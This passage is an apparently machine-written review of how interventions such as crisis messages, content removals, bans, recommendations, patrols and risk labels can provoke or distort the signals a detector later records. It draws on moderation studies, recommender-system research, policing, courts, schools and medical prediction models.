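An automated detector can't reveal suspicion through tone of voice or fidgeting, as an interrogator can, so the person reacts only to what the system shows them. A "Help is available" message is much less hostile than a burst of noise in the headphones, and most people will have less to retaliate against. A refusal worded as an accusation of bad intentions is closer to the provocation in the experiments.

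The man with the essay can also see the intervention and guess the reason for it, while the targets in the noise game did not know that anyone had called them cruel. His awareness could weaken the loop, because he can correct the mistake by saying that he is well, or strengthen it, because knowing that the system has taken him for a patient is what makes him angry.

Fixed rules can make software as unresponsive to a good explanation as a detective who is too proud to be proved wrong, even though software has no need to prove itself right. Once the defence by Ma and colleagues has refused, it keeps refusing, so a good explanation has as little effect on it as on the most stubborn interrogator in the experiment.

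Software also makes the same error everywhere. Some of the interrogators expected innocence, and a suspect could get one of them by luck, but everyone who uses a chatbot faces the same detector. If it counts anger at a hotline message as danger, it will do so for every user who gets angry in that way, and starting a new conversation won't help.

On the other hand, a system can keep an exact record of what it did just before the person reacted, whereas the first opponents in the noise game seemed unaware of how much they had influenced the targets. That record is useful only if the detector takes it into account. Some of the students who judged the recorded interrogations could hear the pressure on the suspect, but Kassin and colleagues concluded that the listeners as a group made too little allowance for it. A detector that reads the whole conversation could likewise make too little allowance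 for the hotline message when it scores the angry reply that follows.

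## Does moderating people online make them behave worse?

On average, moderation does not make people behave worse online. In the strongest studies, people whose comments a platform removes break fewer rules afterwards. But after large bans, a small share of people become much more hostile, which an average can hide. These studies measure the third link of the loop, whether a person's reaction shows in recorded behaviour. Many also bear on the fourth, because the researchers score that behaviour with an automated classifier or count how often the platform intervenes again. Unlike the man with the essay, most of the people studied had broken a rule or belonged to a hostile community.

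### Comment removal

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Volunteer moderators remove comments that break the forum's rules, for example by being rude. They usually reply to explain the reason and how to appeal, and a third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines whether removing a comment improves what the commenter writes next.

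We can't tell whether moderation makes people behave worse by comparing each person's comments before and after a removal. Someone who has just posted their angriest comment of the week will probably calm down whether or not a moderator steps in. On the forum, people's rule-breaking had been increasing up to the comment that moderators removed, which fits this pattern.

Srinivasan and colleagues got around the problem by using the moderators' delays, in a design they call "delayed feedback". About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some people kept commenting in the meantime. Suppose a moderator removes Ann's comment three hours after she posts it, and Ben's after five. Comparing Ann's comments just before and just after the three-hour mark shows how she changed when her comment was removed. The same comparison for Ben, whose comment is still up at three hours, shows how much someone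 changes over that period without a removal. Subtracting Ben's change from Ann's gives the effect of the removal.

| Behaviour | Simple before-and-after analysis | Delayed-feedback analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | Fell | Fell |
| Swearing | Fell | No clear change |
| Changing someone's mind | Rose | No reliable change |
| Other users' votes | Rose | No reliable change |
| Frequency of commenting | Rose | Not testable |

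The simple analysis of 2,752 removals found broad improvement, but the causal design found only a drop in rule-breaking. It also found no sign of a backlash, as people did not swear more after a removal, even when they kept commenting in the same discussion.

The delayed-feedback analysis covers only the next comment from people who kept commenting. People were somewhat more likely to leave the forum after one of their comments was removed. Srinivasan and colleagues also assume that moderators never remove an acceptable comment, so their study can't show how people react to a false alarm.

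Facebook's automated moderation is closer to the detectors in chatbots, because it acts when a score crosses a threshold. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher one it deleted them and warned the commenter. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are very similar, so a sharp difference in how the two groups of commenters behave afterwards is probably an effect of the deletion.

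In the following week, first-time offenders just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted. Deletion reduced this by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced the number of comments they wrote by about a third. Over four weeks, the drop in commenting was no longer clear, but they still had 0.19 fewer comments hidden or deleted. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had 0.28 fewer. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the same discussion, as long as the discussion was short.

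This is the best evidence that the loop is not common. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted how often Facebook intervened again after deleting a comment, and found that the number fell. It would have risen if people's reactions to deletions regularly set off the detector. Deleted comments near the threshold are also the ones the classifier is least sure about, so they probably include many of its false alarms.

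Some commenters may simply have learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier misses. The study also compares deletion with hiding, because Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the threshold. Hiding had no clear effect on later behaviour. Facebook sends its warning only with a deletion, so many people whose comments were hidden may not have noticed, in which case the second link would fail.

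A more recent study of Reddit, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), tracked 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025 and also found that most users did not have another removal. Users were more likely to keep posting within the rules, and less likely to cut back sharply, when a bot rather than a human moderator explained the removal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally.

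The comparison does not show causation, and bots handle easier cases. More than half of the bots' removals concerned matters such as a new or unverified account, compared with about a sixth of those by individual moderators. The bots' advantage still persisted within each kind of violation. Longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, especially after harmful posts, and a warm tone was associated with fewer. But moderators may write longer explanations to people they already expect to cause trouble.

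### Down-votes and harsh early moderation

The clearest evidence that criticism makes people behave worse comes from votes by other users. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) covers 42 million comments on four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart. The researchers trained a model to predict from a comment's words alone how well readers would receive it. They then paired users with similar histories who had written equally good comments by this measure but had received very different votes.

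Commenters whose comments were badly received wrote worse ones over their next three, while those whose comments were well received did not clearly improve. The badly received commenters also posted about 30% more often than before, and they voted down more of other people's comments in the following week. Commenters who received no votes posted about 15% less often.

Readers also judged criticised authors more harshly than their writing justified. On CNN, the share of up-votes on these authors' later comments in the same discussion was 48 percentage points lower than their words predicted. This resembles a detector with high persistence, in which an old score keeps raising new ones. A platform that used votes to find troublemakers would therefore overestimate how much the authors had changed. The true gap may be smaller, because the model predicted votes only weakly (a correlation of 0.22)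 and so missed much of what readers disliked.

*Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015), by the same researchers, examined deletions by moderators. Among new users matched for the quality of their early posts, those who had four or more of their first five posts deleted wrote worse afterwards than those who had few deleted. Harsh treatment may have caused this, but the moderators may also have recognised something in those users that the matching missed.

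The two studies are weaker evidence about cause than the Facebook and ChangeMyView studies, because they rely on matching to make the groups comparable. They also measure something different, since a person can write worse comments without breaking a rule. The commenter can't learn from a down-vote what to change. A crisis message sent to someone who is well has the same drawback, because that person has no fault to correct.

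### Warnings and other messages

Researchers can test messages more rigorously than removals because they can randomly choose who sees a message. In a large trial on Twitter, Katsaros and colleagues asked people to reconsider before they sent an offensive reply. The prompt made people less likely to send the reply and reduced their offensive tweets later, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026). But a small minority edited their tweets to make them more toxic (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, *The Great Ban*, 2024). These people's harsher wording came straight after the warning, so the trial recorded a provoked signal very directly.

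Other trials used messages that did not single anyone out. On Reddit's science forum, J. Nathan Matias posted the community's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions, which prevented harassment. On the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, showing one screen of friendly guidelines to people joining a group reduced the number of comments that others reported. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Fraiberger, 2026) describes a 20-week trial on X in Nigeria with 73,136 users who had engaged with hate speech. Video messages from celebrities reduced their hateful content by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about three quarters of the reduction lasted another four months.

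These results support friendly messages in general, but they are weaker evidence about hotline messages. A celebrity video implies nothing about the person watching it. The Twitter prompt is the better comparison because, like a hotline message, it appears in response to something the person has just written.

*Filtering Offensive Content* also reports two randomised trials with 200,000 Nextdoor users, in which filtering offensive content changed who saw it but not how people behaved. This agrees with what Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found about hiding comments on Facebook.

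### Restricting a whole community

In June 2019 Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald, a large forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which removed it from search results and showed visitors a warning. In February 2020 Reddit allowed only approved users to start new discussions there, and most members soon left for other forums or another website. Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, followed 2,239 of the most regular members. They scored the members' comments with Perspective, Google's tool for measuring toxicity, and compared the scores with a projection of what they would have been without the interventions.

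Over the 30 weeks after the quarantine, 12.6% of these members' comments in the forum were severely toxic, compared with a projected 13.6%. The share fell sharply at first, then climbed, and after about six months was higher than before the quarantine. Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the quarantine increased toxicity in the long term. But toxicity was already rising before the quarantine, so the figures are equally consistent with the quarantine having reduced it temporarily.

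The evidence for a backlash is stronger after the second intervention. The share of members' comments elsewhere on Reddit that were severely toxic was 9.8%, compared with a projected 9.5%. The period overlapped with the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when toxicity surged. When those weeks were excluded, the increase in the share of severely toxic comments remained, but an increase in the median toxicity score disappeared.

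The number of severely toxic comments probably did not rise, because the members were also writing less. Multiplying the share of comments that were severely toxic by the average number of comments gives about 380 a day, compared with a projected 395. About a fifth fewer members commented on a typical day than projected. If the members who stopped were the milder ones, the share would have risen even if nobody had become more hostile.

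### Bans

On 29 June 2020 Reddit closed r/The_Donald and about 2,000 other communities for promoting hate. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) studied regular members of 15 of the most popular ones. It compared what they wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the ban with what they wrote in the seven months after, using regular members of three large general forums as a comparison group. Detoxify, an automated classifier, scored every comment from 0 to 1.

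| | Members of banned communities | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| People before the ban | 16,540 | 16,937 |
| Stopped posting on Reddit | 15.6% | About 2% |
| Average toxicity of those who stayed, before | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Average toxicity of those who stayed, after | 0.141 | 0.119 |

Users who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average. The earlier study of the same ban, by Cima and colleagues, reported 6.6%, but it used medians and had no comparison group. Both studies found that about 5% of users, or roughly 700 people, became much more toxic, meaning their scores rose by more than 0.1.

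Both studies describe this as an increase of more than 70%, but they get that figure by dividing 0.1 by the whole group's average score. Someone who started at 0.3 might have risen by only a third. Large changes are also likely to be increases even if they are random, because a score of 0.14 has much more room to rise than to fall. In the comparison group, too, most people whose scores changed by more than 0.25 became more toxic.

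Even so, changes of that size were much rarer in the comparison group, at about 0.2% of users or less, so the ban probably provoked some people. The pattern also held when the later study included only people who had commented steadily before and after the ban, so a few odd comments are unlikely to explain it. Most of those who became more toxic did not post more. Only 16% of users increased both their toxicity and activity.

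Studies of other bans report a similar mixture:

- After Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015, members who stayed on the site reduced their hate speech by at least 80%, according to research that Srinivasan and colleagues summarise.
- *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) examined one of those communities, r/fatpeoplehate. More of its members had very few of their comments voted down after the ban, though this may be partly because they were commenting less.
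- Many members of r/The_Donald moved to a separate website. As Trujillo and Cresci report from earlier research, activity there was lower, but those who moved became more toxic.
- On Wikipedia, people were more likely to break the rules again after a temporary block. The researchers did not claim that the block was the cause, but they found that it mattered whether people thought it was fair.

### How a falling average can hide the loop

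An intervention can calm people on average and still trap a minority in the loop. In the small model of the loop, a false alarm sustains itself if the person's reaction adds at least 0.15 to the score. Call the amount added g. Suppose an intervention slightly calms 95 people (g = −0.05) and angers five (g = 0.3). The average g is about −0.03, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that the intervention calms people, even though the five would still get another intervention after every message.

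A rough calculation from the figures for Reddit's ban shows how much an average can obscure differences between users. If 5% of those who stayed rose by exactly 0.1 while the overall average fell by 0.006, the other 95% must have fallen by about 0.012 on average. The increase among the 5% would have cancelled nearly half of the improvement among the rest. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) concludes from the wider research that no type of moderation works equally well for all users.

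Departures can distort the average in either direction. After Reddit's 2020 ban, they exaggerated the improvement, because the people who left had averaged 0.167 beforehand, compared with 0.147 for those who stayed. Comparing everyone before the ban with those who remained afterwards would show a fall of about 6%, a third of it due to departures. The 4.1% figure avoids this error because it is based on the same people throughout.

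When harmless people leave, the average risk score of those who remain can rise even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose a detector flags 50 harmless users, who score 0.1 on average, and 50 hostile ones, who score 0.5. If moderation offends 30 of the harmless users and they leave, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.39. The company might then conclude that its detector was right about most of the people it flagged.

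The two explanations are also hard to separate in an example closer to self-harm. After Instagram banned 17 tags that promoted eating disorders, new spellings appeared and became more popular than the originals, according to earlier research reported by Srinivasan and colleagues. Posts with the new tags contained more about self-loathing and self-harm. The ban may have made some users worse, or the less committed users may have stopped using such tags.

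Tracking individual users solves only part of the problem, because researchers never see what the people who left would have written. Those people also differed from the users who stayed in more than toxicity. Tessa, Cima and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict who would abandon Reddit after the ban, and users' past activity was more informative than their past toxicity (*Beyond Trial-and-Error*).

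### When the measure counts anger as harm

Toxicity scores can't show whether the people who became more toxic did any more harm. Google describes a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A comment that curses Reddit's administrators for closing a forum could easily fit that description, even if it hurts nobody. Cima and colleagues checked Detoxify against Perspective on 10,000 comments and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.87), but both classifiers could still be counting anger at a ban as toxicity.

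The ban may therefore have provoked the 700 people to harass other users more, which would be new harm, or mainly to complain about the ban, which would raise their scores without adding risk. Researchers could find out which by having people read the comments and record whom each one attacks.

This weakness in the measurement suggests that an ordinary classifier can give people higher scores after an intervention, which is what the fourth link of the loop requires. But Reddit's administrators decided on the ban, and they applied it to whole communities. Detoxify scored the comments years later for research, so its scores did not lead to any further intervention and the loop did not close.

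The outcome measure in the Facebook and ChangeMyView studies has a different weakness. It included only further interventions, so it missed any provoked comment that wasn't bad enough for a platform or moderator to act on. A user who grumbled about a deletion would not have been counted, although a crisis detector that counts irritation might have scored the same words.

### How rare is a backlash?

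There is a good case that moderation rarely makes people behave worse and that the effect matters little. Reddit's ban was an extreme provocation because it closed communities that people had used for months or years. Many of those people were already hostile, yet about 95% of those who stayed did not become much more toxic. A hotline message is far milder, so it should anger fewer people. On Facebook, where the intervention was an ordinary deletion, later interventions fell for both first-time and repeat offenders. A platform that stopped intervening for fear of a backlash would probably end up with more abuse.

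When false alarms are common, many people can react badly even if they are a small share of those wrongly interrupted. In the earlier example of 100,000 chatbot users, the detector wrongly interrupted about 1,000. If 5% of them reacted badly, that would be about 50 people. The 5% comes from a very different intervention, so this only illustrates the scale.

The results may also not apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Someone whose comment is removed for threatening another user can avoid further trouble by not making threats, but the man with the essay can avoid the hotline message only if he stops writing about that winter. He also has no audience in a private chat, so he has less reason to adjust his tone than someone who wants others to read his posts.

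Neither the Facebook study nor the ChangeMyView study separates mistaken removals from correct ones. If most removals were correct and made people more careful, average misbehaviour would fall even if the mistaken ones regularly made people angry.

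## What do loops in recommendation, policing and risk assessment add?

Studies of moderation examine how people react to a system. Research on recommendation, policing, courts and schools also examines how a system's decisions feed back into its data. None of this research concerns chatbots, and much of it consists of models and simulations. It applies mostly to the slow version of the loop, in which a company retrains a detector on its own logs. It also shows that loops that look alike in a log can need different remedies.

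*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the machine-learning process that a decision affects. The types that Fybish and Susnjak list from it can be grouped into three.

| What the decision changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What the system observes | Police record more crime where they patrol, although crime has not changed | Collect data that do not depend on the decisions, or correct for where the system looked |
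| What people do | A man gets angry at a hotline message | Change the intervention, or allow for it when scoring the reaction |
| What the labels record | A bank charges a customer more because it expects a default, and the customer defaults | Record the decision with the outcome, and estimate the outcome under other decisions |

A label is the answer that developers train and test a system on, such as "defaulted". When a decision changes the label, the effect is especially hard to notice, because the prediction then appears correct when tested. One loop can also involve several of these changes. The man's anger is behaviour, but it also becomes a label if a rater marks it as danger in the data for the next detector.

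### Recommendation

A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or product, learns largely from clicks, and people can click only on what it shows them. An item that it shows often therefore collects clicks, which leads the system to show it again. The person may have the same tastes as before but fewer chances to click on other things they like, or seeing the item may have made them like it more.

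*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) isolated the effect of exposure by simulating 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user chose one item based on their own tastes and the item's place in a recommended list. When the researchers trained a recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect then faded. When they retrained it every round, the choices became more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, and users were no better off. This happened with every recommender except one that picked items at random. Someone reading the logs might wrongly conclude that the users' tastes had converged. In preliminary tests, reweighting the data to allow for the recommender's influence reduced the problem.

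Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if tastes do change. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item can be any number, and it determines the chance of a click:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−interest))

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of clicking. Suppose each click raises interest by 0.5 and each ignored showing lowers it by 0.5. (The simulation used steps of at most 0.01.) Two people both start at 0. One happens to click, so her interest rises to 0.5 and her chance of clicking next time rises to 62%. If she clicks again, her interest rises to 1.0 and her chance to 73%. The other happens not to click, so his interest falls to −0.5 and his chance to 38%. They now differ only because of luck, and each further showing will tend to widen the gap.

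Jiang and colleagues proved that, under conditions like these, a user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing eventually grows without limit, either positively or negatively, which they call degeneration. A recommender given the user's exact interests caused faster degeneration than two that estimated them from clicks, because it kept showing what the user already liked. Recommending at random from a fixed set of items slowed degeneration but did not stop it. The best remedy they found was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate, so that no item had to be shown forever.

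Reweighting the logs, which helped in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, could not undo a change in users' tastes. But the model only assumes that clicking raises interest, and real interests are hard to observe.

Exposure alone may explain little of what people watch. According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, showing a title to an average user triples the chance that they will watch it. But this effect accounts for only 6.8% of the difference in viewing between people who get a recommendation and people who don't. Existing tastes account for 51.3%, and targeting accounts for the other 41.9%. Netflix recommends titles to people whom a recommendation is especially likely to sway.

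A field experiment with a protective message comes closer to the safety loop. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, which in spring 2022 had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers it was time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the recommender favoured these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until it had shown each user one. Late-night use among 100,000 of these users was 14.75% higher during the campaign than among 100,000 others, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

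Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned through the reminders that some users responded well to celebrity videos it had rarely shown them, and then adjusted their feeds to hold their attention better. In support of this, the effect outlasted the campaign, and feeds shifted towards categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content, such as games and anime. Viewing of live streams, which this recommender does not select, did not change.

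However, the researchers did not observe the recommender's updates directly. Users also became more likely to watch what it showed them in almost every category. The recommender may have chosen better videos within each category, but users may instead have wanted to use the app more, which Luo and colleagues cannot fully rule out. Two other details are hard to explain. After the campaign, celebrity videos' share of the feed rose by only 0.6% in relative terms, compared with 3.9% for games. And only 18.5% of the group received a reminder, so late-night use must have nearly doubled among the people whom the campaign caused to see one, which is a remarkably large effect for one short video.

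Whatever the mechanism, the reminder increased the behaviour it was meant to reduce, and there is no sign that it did so by upsetting anyone. This is good evidence that an intervention can change the behaviour a system records, but weaker evidence that the system then learned from the change.

### Policing

Police records for two areas can diverge even if behaviour in both stays the same. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine one officer who covers two areas. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, marked with its area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball for that area. The other area gets no new records that day.

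Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball for each. By chance, the officer's first discovery is in A. A now has two of the three balls, so the chance that the next patrol goes there is 67%. Second and third discoveries in A raise that chance to 75% and then 80%. After three discoveries, half of all cities like this one would have a split this lopsided, with four balls for one area and one for the other.

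The proportions settle because each new ball changes them less than the one before. But where they settle is random, and from this starting point every long-run split is equally likely. If the urn starts with many balls, the old records largely determine the result. If past patrol habits have left 60 balls for A and 30 for B, about two thirds of patrols will go to A indefinitely, and no one will be able to tell from the records that the areas are the same.

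Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100%. But a rough calculation from the urn's average course suggests that B would reach 90% of patrols only after more than 30 billion recorded crimes. The drift is much faster when old records expire and the crime rates differ more. In simulations based on estimated drug crime in Oakland, with records that gradually dropped out, patrols converged on one of two areas within 1,000 days, although it had only 56.7% of the crime.

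Residents' crime reports can limit the drift because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Under the paper's formula, giving these reports half the weight would send about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland area, which is close to the correct share. This assumes that people in both areas report crime equally reliably.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction, which is to discard a larger share of the crimes that police discover in places they visit often. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, and finds a crime on every tenth visit. A gains nine records and B one. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 for each, which correctly shows that crime is equal in the two places. In simulations, the correction brought the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing system, close to the true crime rates on average. The paper does not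 test it in a real police department.

The correction works because the patrols in the model change only what police see, and neither deter crime nor provoke it. A chatbot company could have the same problem if its reviewers read only the conversations that a detector had flagged, because they could find risk only in those. Reading a random sample of the other conversations would help. But the man with the essay did write an angry reply, and correcting for how often the system looked at him would not change what he wrote.

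### Courts

*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) raises the concern that a risk score could help cause the crime it predicts. In the paper's invented example, police arrest Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, for a drug offence. A tool rates him as high risk, so the judge sends him to prison instead of giving him probation. Another prisoner extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and after his release he kills a man who owes the gang money. The prediction was correct only because it led to the prison sentence.

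This can happen only if scores affect sentences. When a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of being the driver in a drive-by shooting, it listed risk assessment tools among its reasons for ruling out probation. It later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that the court should have asked what it would have done if the score had been different. The case shows that a court can give weight to a score, but not how often a score changes a sentence.

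For a high risk score to help make itself true, prison must also make people more likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than similar people who received a suspended sentence or community service. Other studies found similar effects for detention before trial. But comparisons of similar people can miss something that the judge noticed, and the paper cites only studies that support its argument. Prison could also make some people less likely to reoffend, for example through treatment or deterrence, in which case a high score would help prevent the reoffending it predicted.

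The Pennsylvania study of involuntary hospitalization is stronger evidence that confinement can lead to more violent-crime charges, but its subjects were psychiatric patients on a ward, not defendants in prison. The combined evidence makes it plausible that risk scores are self-fulfilling for some defendants, but doesn't show that this is typical.

If it does happen, an ordinary accuracy test could miss it. Suppose a score contains no information about who will reoffend, and 30% of people reoffend after prison and 20% after probation. Judges send 80% of high scorers to prison but 20% of low scorers. Then 28% of high scorers reoffend, compared with 22% of low scorers, so the score seems to predict reoffending. Comparing people who received the same sentence removes the difference.

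Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want tools to predict each person's chance of reoffending under each possible sentence, and they know of none that does. The score that strongly influenced COMPAS, the tool in Loomis's case, did not account for any effect of the sentence, as the score's creators acknowledged. Such predictions would be hard to get right, because judges choose sentences partly for reasons that are also related to reoffending. A chatbot company would face the same problem if it tested a detector by checking whether flagged users later became hostile. It would at least need to record which of those users had seen a hotline message.

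### Schools

A warning that a student may drop out is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, call this a "self-negating prophecy". They studied a system that Wisconsin used from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first.

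The system was good at sorting students by risk. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The result is mixed for a warning system, because it identified the students who were struggling, but whatever the schools did for them had not closed the gap.

To test whether the labels had any effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of a cutoff. Those who narrowly received a high-risk label were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those who narrowly missed it, but the 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped a good deal or not at all, so the increase in graduation that Farina and Perdomo cite is less certain than it appeared.

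The system also consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating, as we would expect if the help worked. But it did so for students without a high-risk label too, so help is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not systematically record what schools did in response to the scores, so nobody can check directly.

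Labels might discourage students as well. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin object to the term "high risk" and call it unmotivating for students who are already struggling. Their account doesn't show that the label lowered anyone's chance of graduating. If the label did have that effect, the comparison at the cutoff would combine the harm with the benefit of any help, so a small overall effect could hide a larger harm and a larger benefit.

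Perdomo and colleagues argue that information about schools and districts could target help about as well as individual scores do. Helping whole schools would also avoid giving any student a personal label to resent.

### Reacting to being judged

The man with the essay reacts to the judgement itself. Someone who clicks on a video is responding to the video, and the residents in the urn model do not respond to the patrols. Terrell's troubles come from prison, and would have been the same if the judge had sent him there without seeing a score. The Wisconsin students are the most similar to the man with the essay, because they object to what the label implies about them.

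But their reactions would take years to affect the system. The model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because the state had to wait to see who graduated. If a label discouraged one of those earlier students, that could change younger students' scores about five years later.

The man can reply to a hotline message within seconds, and a conversation-level detector adds his reply to the same score that triggered the message. He could receive several more messages before the company retrains anything. Correcting the training data, as Ensign and colleagues do for patrols, might protect later users but would come too late to help him in that conversation.

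## How can a provoked signal be told from risk that was already there?

In one person, a provoked signal usually can't be told from risk that was already there. Once the man with the essay has seen the hotline message and replied angrily, nobody can observe how he would have replied without it. Across a large group, a company can find out how much of the signal its interventions provoke by randomly choosing which cases receive them. Ordinary accuracy tests don't make this comparison, and provoked behaviour can even improve a detector's results on those tests.

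Suppose a detector checks 10,000 conversations, of which 100 involve real risk. It flags 80 of those and 495 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 out of 575. Suppose 99 of the 495 people flagged by mistake react angrily to the intervention, and the company logs their replies as escalations. When the company later tests the detector against these logs, those 99 false alarms count as correct.

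| | In reality | According to the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | 100 | 199 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 179 |
| Precision | 13.9% | 31.1% |
| Share of risky conversations caught | 80% | 90% |

The detector is the same as before and all 99 people were safe, but its measured precision has more than doubled.

### Medical models that do harm and still test well

The same thing can happen in medicine when the outcome is death or illness instead of an angry message. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. A hospital has been offering radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, and decides to restrict it to those with the longest survival predicted by a model. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better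 to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner without it, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates the groups at least as well as before.

A common measure of this separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the chatbot example, the true AUC is 0.875, but calculating it from the logs would give 0.93.

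A rising AUC can be a sign of harm. Suppose a hospital that previously treated nobody starts treating the patients whom a model rates as high-risk. The low-risk patients' care has not changed, so the gap in outcomes between the two groups can widen, raising the AUC, only if the high-risk patients do worse than before. If the treatment helps them, the gap narrows and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen would then be withdrawing a model that was helping patients.

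Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved this for a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and the same mix of patients before and after deployment. They used no patient data, but in their simulations some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. If the result carries over to chatbots, a company whose detector becomes more accurate after it launches a hotline message should check whether the message is provoking people. The increase in accuracy would not prove harm if the company's labels count anger as danger.

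A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that among people given a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, then acting on it has made no difference to outcomes. So a company should not expect a useful crisis detector to be well calibrated both before and after the company starts acting on it.

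Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, point out that some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. If a hospital wrongly rates patients as low-risk and sends them home, some of them die and the doctors learn that something is wrong. But a high-risk prediction that fulfils itself stays accurate "for the wrong reason", so nothing alerts the doctors to the error.

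*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a form of life support, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Even if ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

### What happens when the detector learns from these results

Retraining a detector after an intervention can build the intervention's effect into the new scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises patients' risk of an emergency admission. A risk score identifies the danger, so doctors take patients off the drug. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is. Doctors who relied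 on the new score might start prescribing the drug again.

Their model assumes that interventions lower risk, which makes successive scores swing up and down. Suppose a group's risk is 30% with no intervention, and acting on a score lowers the risk by half of that score. The first score is 30%, which brings the risk down to 15%. A detector retrained on that result gives a score of 15%, so the response is weaker and the risk rises to 22.5%. The scores eventually settle at 20%. If the effect is strong enough, they end up alternating between two values instead.

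Provocation raises the measured risk instead of lowering it. If a group's risk is 30% without intervention, and acting on a score adds half of that score to the measured risk, the detector's score starts at 30% and rises with each retraining to 45%, 52.5% and so on, towards 60%. The score then stays stable, but the group's measured risk is twice what it would be without the detector. Because the scores climb smoothly instead of swinging, the engineers might think that users were really getting worse. Liley and colleagues warn that analysts who keep updating a model tend to attribute its errors to a changing world when interventions based on the model caused them.

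*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This leaves less data to learn from. For a chatbot, it would also mean giving less weight to the conversations in which the detector fired, which contain most of the real crises.

### The difference that no log contains

To separate provocation from existing risk, researchers need to know:

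effect of the intervention = the person's later signal with it − the same person's later signal without it

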